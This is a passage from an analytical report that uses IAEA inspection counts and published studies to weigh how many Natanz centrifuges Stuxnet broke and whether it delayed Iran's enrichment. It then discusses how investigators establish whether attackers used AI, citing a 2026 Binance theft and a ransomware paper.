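| 24 May 2010 | 8,528 | 3,936 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 Aug 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 Nov 2010 | 8,426 | up to 4,816 | – | – | – |

The figures come from IAEA reports, starting with the February 2009 report. The exception is the August 2009 row, which gives the number of cascades multiplied by 164.

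### From cascade counts to about 1,000 machines

In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, used these reports to estimate Stuxnet's damage. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) traced the trouble to unit A26. The number of its cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 in the spring of 2009 to 10 in August and 6 in November, while the others kept spinning without uranium. The unit had a much bigger problem some time in the next three months, and by the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected machines in 11 of its 18 cascades. Nearly all of A24, which used the same model of centrifuge, kept enriching throughout.

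Those 11 cascades had room for 1,804 machines (11 × 164), but the IAEA reported only that "a number of centrifuges" had been disconnected. The public counts therefore give only an upper limit on the losses in A26. Albright and colleagues wrote that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, implying that they had broken, but did not show how they got from 1,804 to 1,000.

Better support for the estimate of 1,000 centrifuges appeared two months later. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, drew on European-based diplomats who knew the IAEA's records. The agency's cameras had filmed workers carrying out crates of broken equipment. Over about six months from late 2009, Iran dismantled more than 10 percent of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and hundreds of new ones then arrived. The journalist Kim Zetter (2011) reported that 1,000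 to 2,000 were replaced within a few months, compared with about 800 in a normal year. The estimate of 1,000 is at the low end of these accounts, and it depends more on what people with access said about unpublished records than on the published counts.

The number of centrifuges installed is little help in choosing between 1,000 and 2,000. It fell by only 82 between November and January, and

change in machines installed = machines added − machines removed

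The IAEA's published total fell by 82 centrifuges, from 8,692 in November to 8,610 in January, but this net change doesn't show how many machines Iran replaced. The total would fall by 82 whether Iran removed 1,000 machines and installed 918 or removed 2,000 and installed 1,918. The totals also may not be counts of individual machines. At 164 machines per cascade, they equal exactly 53 and 52.5 full cascades, which suggests that the IAEA multiplied the number of cascades by 164 and counted the 11 damaged ones as full.

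Later writers have stated the figure with growing confidence. In December 2010 ISIS called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the apparent damage and listed several open questions. Its February 2011 update, quoted at length in Seenthis' *#stuxnet files*, said it was increasingly accepted that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 machines. *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017) presented the figure as fact, citing the ISIS update rather than new evidence.

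### The match with the malicious code

Stuxnet's code was a separate source of evidence. It contained two attack routines, which analysts named after the Siemens controllers they targeted, the 315 and the 417.

The 315 routine changed the speed of the motors. It treated 1,064 hertz (cycles per second) as their normal frequency, the same figure a government official who followed Iran's programme had given ISIS for the IR-1 in 2008. The routine also ordered the motors up to 1,410 hertz, close to the speed at which the IR-1's aluminium rotor breaks. Albright and colleagues calculated whether a centrifuge could reach that speed in the 15 minutes the attack allowed. At 0.3525 hertz per second, it would gain about 317 hertz. A centrifuge that started at 1,064 hertz would reach 1,381, and one that started at 1,007, where Iran often ran its centrifuges, would reach 1,324. Both are below 1,410, although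 the rotor might break sooner if it passed through a speed at which it vibrates violently. Independent safety systems might also have emptied the machines before they broke. The code could plausibly break centrifuges, but the number it broke can't be worked out from the code alone.

The 417 routine produced a more striking match. In *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010), Ralph Langner, a German control-systems expert, pointed out that the code stored 984 inputs in an array of 6 × 164, the same as the number of centrifuges in six IR-1 cascades. He concluded that the "about 1,000" machines in the ISIS report were exactly 984. ISIS found that the array also matched the internal layout of a Natanz cascade, and called this perhaps the strongest evidence that the plant was the target.

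The match is much weaker evidence of the damage. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* confirms that the 417 routine was written for six groups of 164 devices, but also reports that it was disabled and incomplete, so the routine in that version can't have destroyed 984 machines. Langner's "six damaged cascades" also came from ISIS, which had divided its estimate of 1,000 machines by 164 to convey its size. Multiplying six by 164 gives 984, a more precise number that rests on no new measurement. The inspectors' own reports pointed to 11 affected cascades.

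An earlier version of the worm, discovered later, offers another explanation for the number six. ISIS's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes this version, apparently active by late 2007, which closed valves in six of a unit's 18 cascades. Its attack used the same grouping as the 417 array but began about two years before the losses in A26.

The case for Stuxnet as the cause therefore combines evidence from the code with inspection data. In *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, Albright and Stricker (November 2010) had judged that what was then known of the code was not enough to show that centrifuge plants were the target, because the motor-control devices it searched for had many other uses. ISIS could not confirm that Natanz used those devices. The matches in speed and layout made the target much clearer, and the inspection data showed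 a large failure at about the right time.

### What Iran said

Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", but that Iran had caught it before it harmed any equipment. Six days later Reuters reported that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had admitted that the attackers had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

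Both men had reason to play down the damage, so Ahmadinejad's admission is stronger evidence that machines failed than that the number was small. Salehi's date puts the worm's arrival around the middle of 2009, a few months before the large losses in A26. Albright and colleagues thought the IAEA's data implied far more serious disruption than either man acknowledged. Without those data, outsiders would have had only the two men's statements to choose between.

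### Subtracting normal breakage

Even if Iran replaced 1,000 centrifuges, Stuxnet did not necessarily break all of them. Officials close to the IAEA told ISIS that up to 10 percent of the machines could fail in a normal year. With about 8,700 installed, that is up to 870 a year, close to Zetter's figure of 800. At that rate, about 435 would fail in six months, leaving about 565 of the 1,000 that would not otherwise have failed.

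That calculation assumes that idle machines fail as often as running ones. On 2 November 2009, only 36 cascades, or 5,904 machines, were enriching or under vacuum. If the 10 percent annual failure rate applies only to these, normal breakage over six months would be about 295 machines and the excess about 705. If all 1,000 machines failed within the three months between the two reports, normal breakage would be about 148 and the excess about 850. Across these cases, the counterfactual harm would be roughly 565 to 850 centrifuges, or 57 to 85 percent of the number replaced.

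The range also assumes that nothing else was wrong with A26. Poor manufacturing or assembly could have caused many machines to fail together. Albright and colleagues considered this possible but unusual, since A24 had come first and run relatively well, and bad parts would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. The first reason uses A24 as a comparison group, like the untreated groups in the previous section. The comparison is attractive because A24 had the same model of centrifuge in the same plant, but Stuxnet may have attacked A24 as well, with Iran replacing the broken machines quickly enough to hide the damage. Or A24 may have had different control equipment that the worm did not target.

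The discovery of the earlier version also raises doubts about the baseline. In 2010 ISIS cited its 2008 interview as confirmation that the centrifuges broke unusually often even without the malware. If an earlier Stuxnet was already closing valves by late 2007, some of that "normal" breakage may have been sabotage. If the normal rate was below 10 percent, more of the failures in 2009 and 2010 could be due to the attack, and the damage estimate would also need to include the earlier sabotage.

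### Why these records carry weight

The IAEA published its February 2010 report four months before anyone discovered Stuxnet, so the agency could not have adjusted its counts to fit a theory about a cyberattack. By contrast, investigators who arrive after an attack often have to rely on what the victim remembers or chooses to reveal.

The agency also had records from before the losses, so analysts could see that A26 had been working well in the spring of 2009. Because inspections were regular, analysts could narrow the main failure to the three months between 2 November and 31 January. If inspectors had visited only in February 2009 and August 2010, they would have seen that the plant had grown from 5,537 to 8,856 installed machines, with only 164 fewer enriching.

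Regular inspections also let people test predictions. At the end of 2010, Langner expected that Stuxnet had already damaged many more than 984 machines, and said the next IAEA inspection would settle the question. In February 2011, ISIS still put the losses at about 1,000, and Warrick reported that the agency's next report was expected to show steady or slightly higher production. Neither supports Langner's prediction.

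Finally, the inspectors counted physical objects. A centrifuge is either in place or missing, so a count from May can be compared directly with one from November. However, few victims of cyberattacks have an outside observer on site before the attack, and getting this kind of access is also the main difficulty in inspecting AI companies' records.

### What the counts can miss

Each quarterly figure describes a single day, so it can miss a temporary shutdown. Iran was enriching in 29 cascades on 5 November 2010, in none on 16 November, and in 28 by 22 November, according to the IAEA report circulated in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010). The regular counts for early November and the following February would not have shown this complete shutdown. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, could not tell whether Stuxnet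 had caused it or whether any equipment had broken. They also found that output per centrifuge had dropped by about 10 percent since the previous report, but warned that the drop was hard to interpret because more than 1,000 extra centrifuges had started enriching at some unknown point in the period.

On 2 November 2009, 4,756 of the 8,692 installed centrifuges were not enriching, and losing an idle machine did not immediately reduce production. By Iran's own estimates, output rose while it was removing machines, from about 85 kg of low-enriched gas a month between June and October 2009 to about 115 kg a month between late November and late January. The number of centrifuges lost therefore does not settle the dispute over whether the attack slowed Iran's nuclear programme.

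The production figures are uncertain over short periods. Iran estimated that it had made 257 kg in the ten weeks to 29 January 2010, but the IAEA could confirm only 159 kg of product taken out of the plant. Much of the remaining gas was probably still in the pipework and the cold traps that collect it. By 1 May the gap had narrowed, with 619 kg estimated and 581 kg confirmed, according to the IAEA's report of that month.

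Iran could also replace a broken machine between visits without affecting the count, because the plant's design let engineers isolate and swap one centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running. The November 2010 report gives an idea of how many gaps the earlier totals could have hidden. By then Iran had enlarged six of its 54 cascades to 174 machines each, so the 54 had room for 8,916 machines, but they held only 8,426. The total for the 29 enriching cascades equals their full capacity, so the 490 empty places were apparently all in idle cascades. The figure for machines enriching also came with a caution that some of them were possibly receiving no gas.

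A removed centrifuge also isn't necessarily broken. In January 2010, Iran had emptied one cascade in A28 and was emptying another, even though no cascade in that unit had been under vacuum at either of the two previous counts. The most likely explanation may be that Iran needed those centrifuges as spares for A26. Counting every removal as a breakage would have overstated the damage.

The inspectors' records also contained nothing about the cause of the failures. Zetter later wrote that inspectors noticed in January 2010 that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate, but did not know why. Iran did not have to explain why it replaced machines, and it had never let the agency examine the plant's control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers, which Stuxnet attacked. No one could connect Stuxnet with the missing centrifuges until security researchers had analyzed the worm.

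Inspections also depend on the cooperation of the country being inspected. In May 2009 Iran did not admit inspectors in time for one unannounced visit, citing a security drill it had given advance notice of (IAEA, June 2009). In 2010 the IAEA complained about broken seals, which Iran called accidental, and about Iran's objections to experienced inspectors. In February 2021 Iran told the agency it would end several voluntary measures, including the long-term presence of inspectors and the use of modern monitoring technology (IAEA, 2021).

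## The dispute over whether Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme

Stuxnet probably broke several hundred centrifuges at Natanz, but that number does not show whether the attack reduced or delayed Iran's production of enriched uranium. Analysts who broadly agreed about the damage to the centrifuges disagreed sharply about its effect on production.

Part of the disagreement arose because people measured different things. In February 2011 ISIS, the Washington group that had put the loss at about 1,000 centrifuges, concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The Iran Times pointed out that the Iranian broadcaster PressTV reported only the conclusion about uranium. Both conclusions can be true, because a plant can expand more slowly than planned and still produce more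 each month than before.

Analysts have judged the attack by the machines lost, the uranium produced, the time Iran would need to make enough material for a weapon, and the confidence of the plant's operators. Stuxnet did serious damage as measured by machines lost, but its effect on uranium output is hard to detect at all. Claims about its effect on the time Iran would need range from a delay of five years or more to a gain for Iran. Claims about the operators' confidence are mostly guesses.

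### Who estimated a delay, and on what basis

The longest estimate came from the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, which suggested that the worm may have set Iran back "by five years or more", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* In December 2010, Langner's estimate of two years spread through the press and sites such as Slashdot, which ran *Stuxnet Virus Set Back Iran's Nuclear Program by 2 Years*. Langner reasoned that Iran would have to clean its computers, replace equipment and rebuild centrifuges, so the estimate was a forecast of repair time rather than a measurement of lost output. By then Iran already had 29 cascades enriching, one fewer than at its 2009 peak.

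During 2010, American officials said that technical problems at Natanz left Iran three to five years from being able to make a weapon, and Israeli officials said much the same around the new year. In *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, the nuclear policy analyst Gregory Jones (2011) complained that journalists had combined these statements with the ISIS damage estimate and concluded that a cyberattack had set Iran back by years. But three to five years was the time officials thought Iran still needed, not the time it had lost. Jones had also criticised the American statements in April 2010, two months before anyone outside the operation identified Stuxnet. On 10 January 2011, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the programme had slowed down and credited sanctions (Eurasia Review, *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010*). Even a real slowdown could therefore have had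 several causes.

In June 2012, David Sanger of the New York Times described a secret American and Israeli operation called Olympic Games, which began under President George W. Bush and continued under President Barack Obama (Fidler, 2012). He reported that internal estimates in the Obama administration put the setback at 18 months to two years, and that some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. These estimates were the best informed, because officials could draw on intelligence that outside analysts lacked. But the officials were assessing their own government's operation, and they did not publish their calculations. They also had a reason to welcome a long delay, since it weakened the case for bombing Iran. *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) describes widespread speculation that Israel or the United States would launch air strikes that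 year.

### Uranium output rose

Jones tested the claim of a long delay against the inspectors' production figures. He subtracted each cumulative total from the next, converted the weight of uranium gas into the weight of uranium alone, and divided by the length of the period. The table shows his results alongside the output per machine that Albright and Walrond (2011) calculated in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*. They measured it in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of how much enrichment a machine does. Each range reflects the change in the number of machines running between the start and end of the period.

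| Period | Cascades enriching at the nearest later count | Output, kg of uranium a month | SWU per machine per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–May 2009 | 30 | 53 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Jun–Jul 2009 | 28 | 57 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Aug–Oct 2009 | 24 | 57 | 0.55–0.64 |
| late Nov 2009–Jan 2010 | 23 | 78 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Feb–Apr 2010 | 24 | 81 | 0.90–0.92 |
| May–early Aug 2010 | 23 | 80 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Aug–Oct 2010 | 29 | 91 | 0.78–0.99 |

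The number of cascades enriching uranium fell by 20 to 23 percent, but output rose by about 45 percent while the machines were out of action, because each remaining machine produced about 75 percent more. Jones could find no trace of the attack in the production figures. He calculated that Iran would have lost roughly four months of production if output had fallen in proportion to the number of cascades for about 18 months.

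Albright and Walrond offer a partial explanation for the jump in output per machine. The cascades that stayed on, mostly in the older unit, A24, may have been the better ones, and the average fell again once Iran restarted the damaged unit, A26. Switching off weak machines raises the average but would not normally raise the total, which went from 57 to 78 kg a month. Even if the cascades that Iran shut down had been producing nothing, the output of the others must have risen by more than a third.

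The size of the improvement also depends on the year it is measured from. In the summer of 2008 the machines averaged between 0.69 and 0.80 SWU. They dropped to about 0.5 in the first half of 2009, before the version of Stuxnet that analysts blame for the losses in A26 had reached Iran. Performance in early 2010 was far above the 2009 low, but only about 15 to 33 percent above the summer of 2008.

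### Barzashka's case that Iran gained

*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) made the best-known case that Stuxnet did not set back Iran's nuclear programme. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, published it in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. She used the IAEA's public reports and gave most weight to its physical inventories, which did not depend on Iran's own estimates.

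She found many claims that Stuxnet had crippled the plant but little verifiable evidence. She concluded that the worm could have seriously damaged centrifuges, but that the evidence that it did so was "circumstantial and inconclusive", and that it might never have got into Natanz. The plant's performance had improved every year, including during the supposed attack. She also examined the summer of 2009, when that year's version of the worm began to spread. Between May and August, the number of centrifuges in operation fell by more than 300, but the number being installed grew by almost twice as much, according to passages quoted by Hopkins in *Stuxnet virus may have actually helped the Iranian nuclear program*. She took this as proof that the attack had not hindered Iran's ability to install and run new machines.

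Barzashka also thought the timing was poor. A cyberattack could have given other countries valuable time if Iran had started making weapons-grade uranium, but Iran was not about to do so in 2009 or 2010. Attacking early exposed weaknesses that Iran could then repair, which made later attacks harder. Meanwhile, Iran improved its centrifuges and began enriching to higher concentrations, shortening the time it would need for a bomb, while the rest of the world believed that it had suffered a major setback. She judged that Stuxnet had been "of net benefit to Iran", if Iran's government wanted a weapon or the option of building one.

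Her finding that the evidence is circumstantial has held up well. Langner (2013), who thought Stuxnet highly sophisticated, made the same point later that year in *To Kill a Centrifuge*. He wrote that nobody had information on how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had a completely different cause.

The evidence from the summer of 2009 is weaker. The IAEA's totals show an even larger rise in installed machines than she described, from 7,221 to about 8,300, but these months came before the main failure. From November 2009 the total stayed between about 8,400 and 8,900 for a year, which ISIS could reasonably interpret as slower expansion. The plant's capacity could also explain the plateau. Its three units had room for 54 cascades of 164 machines, or 8,856 in all, and Iran had nearly filled them by November 2009, so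 the count would have levelled off anyway unless Iran opened a fourth unit.

The claim that Stuxnet benefited Iran overall is weaker still, because it requires the attack to have caused Iran's gains. Iran started enriching to about 20 percent in February 2010, at a separate pilot plant at Natanz, and Barzashka counted this towards its shorter path to a bomb. Her published argument does not show that Iran would have held back without Stuxnet. Iran's progress was also visible at the time. The IAEA kept publishing its figures every quarter, and in November 2010 the Los Angeles Times' *Iran ramps up uranium enrichment despite shutdown* (2010) reported to a general audience that production was increasing.

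Better security is a more plausible benefit. Thomas Rid, a cyber-conflict specialist who also worked at King's College London, thought the attack gave Iran a "major incentive" to re-examine its enrichment work, according to a Telegraph story reposted by the blog andrewtheprophet (2013). But stronger defences helped Iran only to the extent that they stopped later attacks, and that benefit has to be weighed against the loss of its machines.

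### The growth path she assumed

Barzashka acknowledged that growth might have been faster without the attack, but maintained that "there was no setback during that period". By "setback" she meant a fall below the level Iran had already reached. But output can keep rising and still fall short of what Iran would otherwise have produced.

In an earlier study, written for the Federation of American Scientists in January 2011, Barzashka found that enrichment capacity had grown more from 2009 to 2010 than from 2008 to 2009 (GPS Daily's *Iran has boosted atomic bomb ability* quotes the passage). This counts against a setback only if the previous year's growth is a fair guide to what Iran would have achieved without the attack. It may not be, because output per machine had slumped in early 2009, which made the following year's growth look strong. The 2007 version of Stuxnet may also have distorted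 this baseline, since ISIS noted in 2013 that it could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. If so, Barzashka was comparing one year of sabotage with another, even though she limited her verdict to the 2009 version.

Other baselines also have problems. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that Iran's capacity had stagnated after rapid early growth, which suggests that Stuxnet had little growth to disrupt, though early sabotage could have caused some of the stagnation. In December 2010, Albright and colleagues compared output with the IR-1 centrifuge's design output and suggested that Iran may have missed its own production targets. However, Iran had never reached the design figure, so using it as the baseline would attribute the effects of the centrifuge's long-standing faults to Stuxnet.

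How much the choice matters can be worked out from the published numbers. According to Jones, 1,900 kg of low-enriched uranium was enough to produce 20 kg of weapons-grade material, which he counted as one weapon's worth. Iran had produced about 1,222 kg by the inventory of 22 November 2009, so it still needed 678 kg:

months to reach 1,900 kg = 678 ÷ monthly output

At the actual rate of about 80 kg a month, this takes 8.5 months and ends in early August 2010, which agrees with Jones's date. The table shows when Iran would have reached the same point without Stuxnet, under four different assumptions about the plant.

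| Plant without the attack | Output, kg a month | Date of reaching 1,900 kg | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays at its 2009 level | 57 | mid-November 2010 | Iran gains 3½ months |
| Output matches the level after Iran restarted six cascades | 91 | early July 2010 | 1 month's delay |
| 30 cascades, all as good as the 2010 average | 102 | mid-June 2010 | 2 months' delay |
| 45 cascades, all as good as the 2010 average | 153 | early April 2010 | 4 months' delay |

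Only the top row shows a gain for Iran, and it assumes that output per machine would not have improved without the attack. This could be true if the breakages led engineers to run the plant more carefully, but nobody has shown that this happened.

The one-month estimate of the delay is the best supported, because it draws on what happened to output when Iran brought cascades back. Going from 23 to 29 cascades in the autumn of 2010 raised output by only 11 kg a month, or less than 2 kg per cascade, compared with an average of 3.4 kg for those already running. Some of the six had not run for the whole period, but output was still only about 90 kg a month early in 2011, as Jones reported in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *What Cyber Attack?* The cascades Iran had lost were apparently poor ones, though Stuxnet may have made them so. Albright and Walrond raise the possibility that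 altered speeds shortened the lives of centrifuges that did not break at once, in which case the one-month estimate is too low.

The estimate of a four-month delay assumes that Iran could have run most of the machines it had installed. The newest unit, A28, was already idle in August 2009, before the worst failures, so something else may have been holding it back. All four calculations start in November 2009 and leave out production lost in the preceding months. Including that lost production would probably add less than two weeks to the delay.

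No assumed rate of growth could make this a two-year delay. Iran passed 1,900 kg in August 2010, 14 months after the 2009 version infected its first Iranian organisations. If the delay had been two years, Iran would otherwise have reached that amount in August 2008, before that version was in use. The official estimate of 18 months to two years must therefore refer to a later milestone, such as a larger plant or a finished weapon, or include the effects of earlier sabotage.

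Stuxnet aside, analysts disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb. Jones thought Iran could turn its uranium stock into a weapon's worth of material in about two and a half months. In a 2011 study, Barzashka estimated that a single crude bomb would take from five months to almost a year. The study also estimated that centrifuge performance had improved by 60 percent, and that this could cut the time to a bomb by as much as 60 percent. A 60 percent rise in output alone cuts the time needed to produce a given amount of material by about 38 percent.

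### Whether Iran was running out of centrifuges

ISIS based another argument for a real setback on Iran's limited supply of centrifuge materials rather than on monthly output. In its February 2011 report, which the Iran Times quotes at length, it estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. About 9,000 were in place, about 1,000 had broken in routine operation, and Stuxnet had destroyed another 1,000. That left enough materials for 1,000 to 4,000 more. Without the attack, Iran would have had enough for 2,000 to 5,000, so Stuxnet would have used up between a fifth and a half of the reserve.

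If this was right, the harm would have appeared later, when Iran ran out of spares or could not expand. Albright and Walrond reported some supporting evidence in October 2011. Experts close to the IAEA had told them that sanctions were causing a shortage of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that Iran needed for part of the rotor. The number of installed machines had also levelled off at around 8,000.

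Langner, by contrast, argued that Iran tolerated constant breakage because it could make centrifuges faster than they crashed. Later counts support him. By November 2013 the IAEA was reporting about 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, Iran's second enrichment plant. That is more than the highest ISIS estimate, even without counting the machines that had broken. Iran may have found new suppliers after 2011, but either way the loss of 1,000 machines did not restrict it for long.

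### What the attackers were trying to do

An attack can succeed without delaying a programme if delay was not its main purpose. Albright and colleagues wrote in 2010 that Stuxnet had failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but may have succeeded for a time if it was meant to break a limited number without being noticed.

Langner tried to infer the aim from the code. Iran had fitted each IR-1 centrifuge with valves that cut it off from the rest of the cascade if it started to vibrate. When several centrifuges in the same group shut down together, the gas pressure around the others rose, and another valve released the excess. The earlier version of Stuxnet took over the controllers that managed this system. A slight rise in pressure makes enrichment less efficient, a larger one puts more stress on the rotors, and at high enough pressure the gas turns solid. The later version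 used the simpler method of changing the rotors' speed.

The Langner Group's *To kill a centrifuge*, a shorter edition of the same analysis, describes a weapon meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives and leave engineers baffled by their own control systems. Such damage would look like ordinary breakage, and inspectors who counted cascades every three months could easily miss it. Langner also argued that between 2008 and 2009 the attackers became more interested in testing a new type of weapon than in delaying Iran. His evidence is that they made less effort to hide, but they could equally have been in a hurry. He kept his estimate of a two-year setback in this analysis, while accepting that Stuxnet might not have caused the problems of 2009.

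The attackers' behaviour is ambiguous too. They infected two of their original targets again in spring 2010 and added a new one in May. In a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, ISIS wondered whether the attackers were disappointed at having destroyed only 1,000 centrifuges or encouraged by it.

If Stuxnet was meant to undermine the operators' confidence, there is very little published evidence that it did. ISIS said that the attack "rattled the Iranians", made them distrust goods bought through smuggling networks, and probably made them hesitate to build another secret plant. The claim about secret plants came from one official at a Western intelligence agency, and most of the rest describes what Iran "must have" felt. The strongest evidence is that Iran shut down many cascades for months, which ISIS thought had probably limited further damage. The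 output lost through such caution is harm caused by the attack, even where no machine broke.

### Lindsay's verdict and the replies to Barzashka

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay wrote that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", a passage quoted by the Cato Institute. He argued that Stuxnet was complex to build, had uncertain effects, and gave a modest advantage to countries that were already powerful. This contradicted the belief of many American officials and scholars that the internet was giving weak countries new power over strong ones by making attack easier than defence.

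This fits a delay of a month or two better than one of two years. But Lindsay relied on the IAEA's reports and ISIS's analyses, supplemented by press accounts, so this is not independent confirmation. Similar conclusions from four researchers using the same inspection reports are weaker evidence than four separate measurements would be.

Intelligence agencies objected to Barzashka's article, insisting that Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013). They may have been right, since the IAEA's figures are all compatible with Iran producing more slowly than it would have without Stuxnet. But the agencies offered no public data to support their claim.

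In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton (2017) proposed a broader measure that compares an operation's value with its cost to both sides. By that measure, a two-month delay could be worthwhile if it helped prevent a war, while a two-year delay might not be if it taught Iran to defend itself and attack others. This measure requires even more assumptions than an estimate of uranium output, because someone has to judge how likely a war was.

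### Good records and a missing comparison

The experts largely agreed on what had happened at Natanz. ISIS, Jones and Barzashka all accepted that the number of working machines had fallen and that output had risen. Disputes over how to interpret the inspection data predated Stuxnet. In December 2009 Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, defended their calculations of the Fordow plant's capacity against two critiques from ISIS.

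Analysts disagreed about how much Natanz would have produced without the attack, which no inspector could have recorded. More frequent visits would have made the inspectors' counts more precise but would not have settled that question. Iran's internal production schedule from early 2009 would have helped, as would maintenance logs showing when and how each machine failed. Proof that the worm had never reached unit A24 would have made that unit a usable comparison group. Only Iran could have provided most of this evidence, and it had little reason to show its attackers how effective the attack had been.

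## Establishing whether AI was used in an attack, and what it contributed

Analysts could connect Stuxnet with the missing centrifuges at Natanz because researchers had a copy of the worm to take apart. There is often no comparable evidence of an AI model's role in an attack, because the victim receives only the finished email or program. The record of how the attacker produced it stays with the attacker or an AI company.

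Actor attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack. Tool attribution is the judgement of whether the attacker used AI, and for which steps. Even firm answers to both do not establish contribution, which is how much worse the AI made the attack. With Fancy Bear's LAMEHUG malware, for example, investigators knew both the group and the tool, but saw no meaningful gain from the AI. Conversely, a model could find the one flaw that makes an intrusion possible and leave no trace in the code that exploits it.

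### Kinds of evidence for AI use

The strongest evidence is usually an AI company's logs, which record the attacker's requests, the model's answers and the time of each. Investigators can match these to events on the victim's network. But the logs cover only one company's models, outsiders can rarely check them, and a request for malicious code doesn't prove that the attacker ran it. If the attacker downloaded a model and ran it privately, no company has any logs.

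Investigators sometimes recover prompts, the written instructions given to a model, from a server or laptop that the attacker used. Prompts show what the attacker wanted, but not always whether the model provided it. Malware that calls a model while it runs is about equally good evidence, because its code usually contains the model's address and the prompts, which anyone with a copy can read. The code shows how the attacker designed the program, but the calls may have failed in a particular attack, for example because the AI company had closed the account.

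Code that merely looks machine-written is weaker evidence. Analysts point to signs such as a tidy comment explaining every line, which language models often produce and criminals seldom bother with. How much such signs prove depends on how often they also appear in malware written without AI. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds of AI use after seeing the code = odds before × P(signs if AI) ÷ P(signs if no AI)

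Suppose that 20 percent of malware authors use AI, and that the signs of AI use appear in 80 percent of malware written with AI and 5 percent of the rest. Before anyone checks for the signs, the odds that a given author used AI are 1 to 4. The signs are 16 times as common in malware written with AI, so finding them raises the odds to 4 to 1, and the probability from 20 to 80 percent.

Now suppose that ordinary programmers use AI too. Malware authors copy much of their code from public projects, so the signs appear in 50 percent of malware whose authors did not use AI. The ratio falls to 1.6, and the same code raises the probability only from 20 to 29 percent. By then, more malware authors would probably be using AI too. If 60 percent were, the code would raise the probability from 60 to 71 percent. An analyst could reasonably believe that the author had used AI, but mainly because most malware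 authors did. These figures are invented, but ordinary programmers' use of AI has made code style less informative in this way. The absence of the signs also proves little, since an attacker can delete comments in seconds.

Unusual speed is even weaker evidence, because ordinary scripts are fast. After thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, the tracing company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought this was probably automation with human oversight rather than an AI agent's work. An investigator at Chainalysis described procedures, set up beforehand by the launderers, that started whenever a wallet received money. A simple script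 can run such procedures. Speed would be better evidence if the launderers had also dealt sensibly with an obstacle nobody could have planned for.

An attacker's claim to have used AI is weak evidence by itself, because extortionists gain from looking formidable. The difficulty of a break-in is also weak evidence, because skilled hackers may not need AI. The FBI blamed the Binance theft on North Korean hackers, who had been robbing cryptocurrency companies for nearly a decade, longer than attackers have had capable language models. Yet four days after the theft, the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) wrote in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* that AI use was unconfirmed but very likely, because the thieves had broken into one of the world's best defended exchanges. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented a remark by Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, that "AI is just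 making hacking so much easier now" as an explanation of the theft, although he was talking about hacking in general.

### The withdrawn paper on AI and ransomware

Analysts can go badly wrong when they infer whether an attack used AI from who carried it out. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83 percent of recorded ransomware attacks (2,272 of 2,811) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". The paper's summary made the much stronger claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at the security company Safe Security.

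The 2,272 total is the number of attacks by eight groups that Siegel and colleagues had labelled as AI users. Every attack by those groups counted, whether or not anyone had found AI in it. The table shows the paper's 2024 attack counts for ten groups and the source the paper cites for each of the eight labels. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and Darktrace, Halcyon and Check Point are security companies.

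| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Labelled an AI user | Source cited for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | yes | CISA advisory on the group |
| RansomHub | 548 | yes | CISA advisory on the group |
| Play | 340 | no | – |
| Akira | 314 | yes | web article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | no | – |
| BlackBasta | 189 | yes | CISA advisory on the group |
| ALPHV | 155 | yes | CISA advisory on the group |
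| Cactus | 93 | yes | Darktrace article on stopping a Cactus attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | yes | Halcyon page on one attack |
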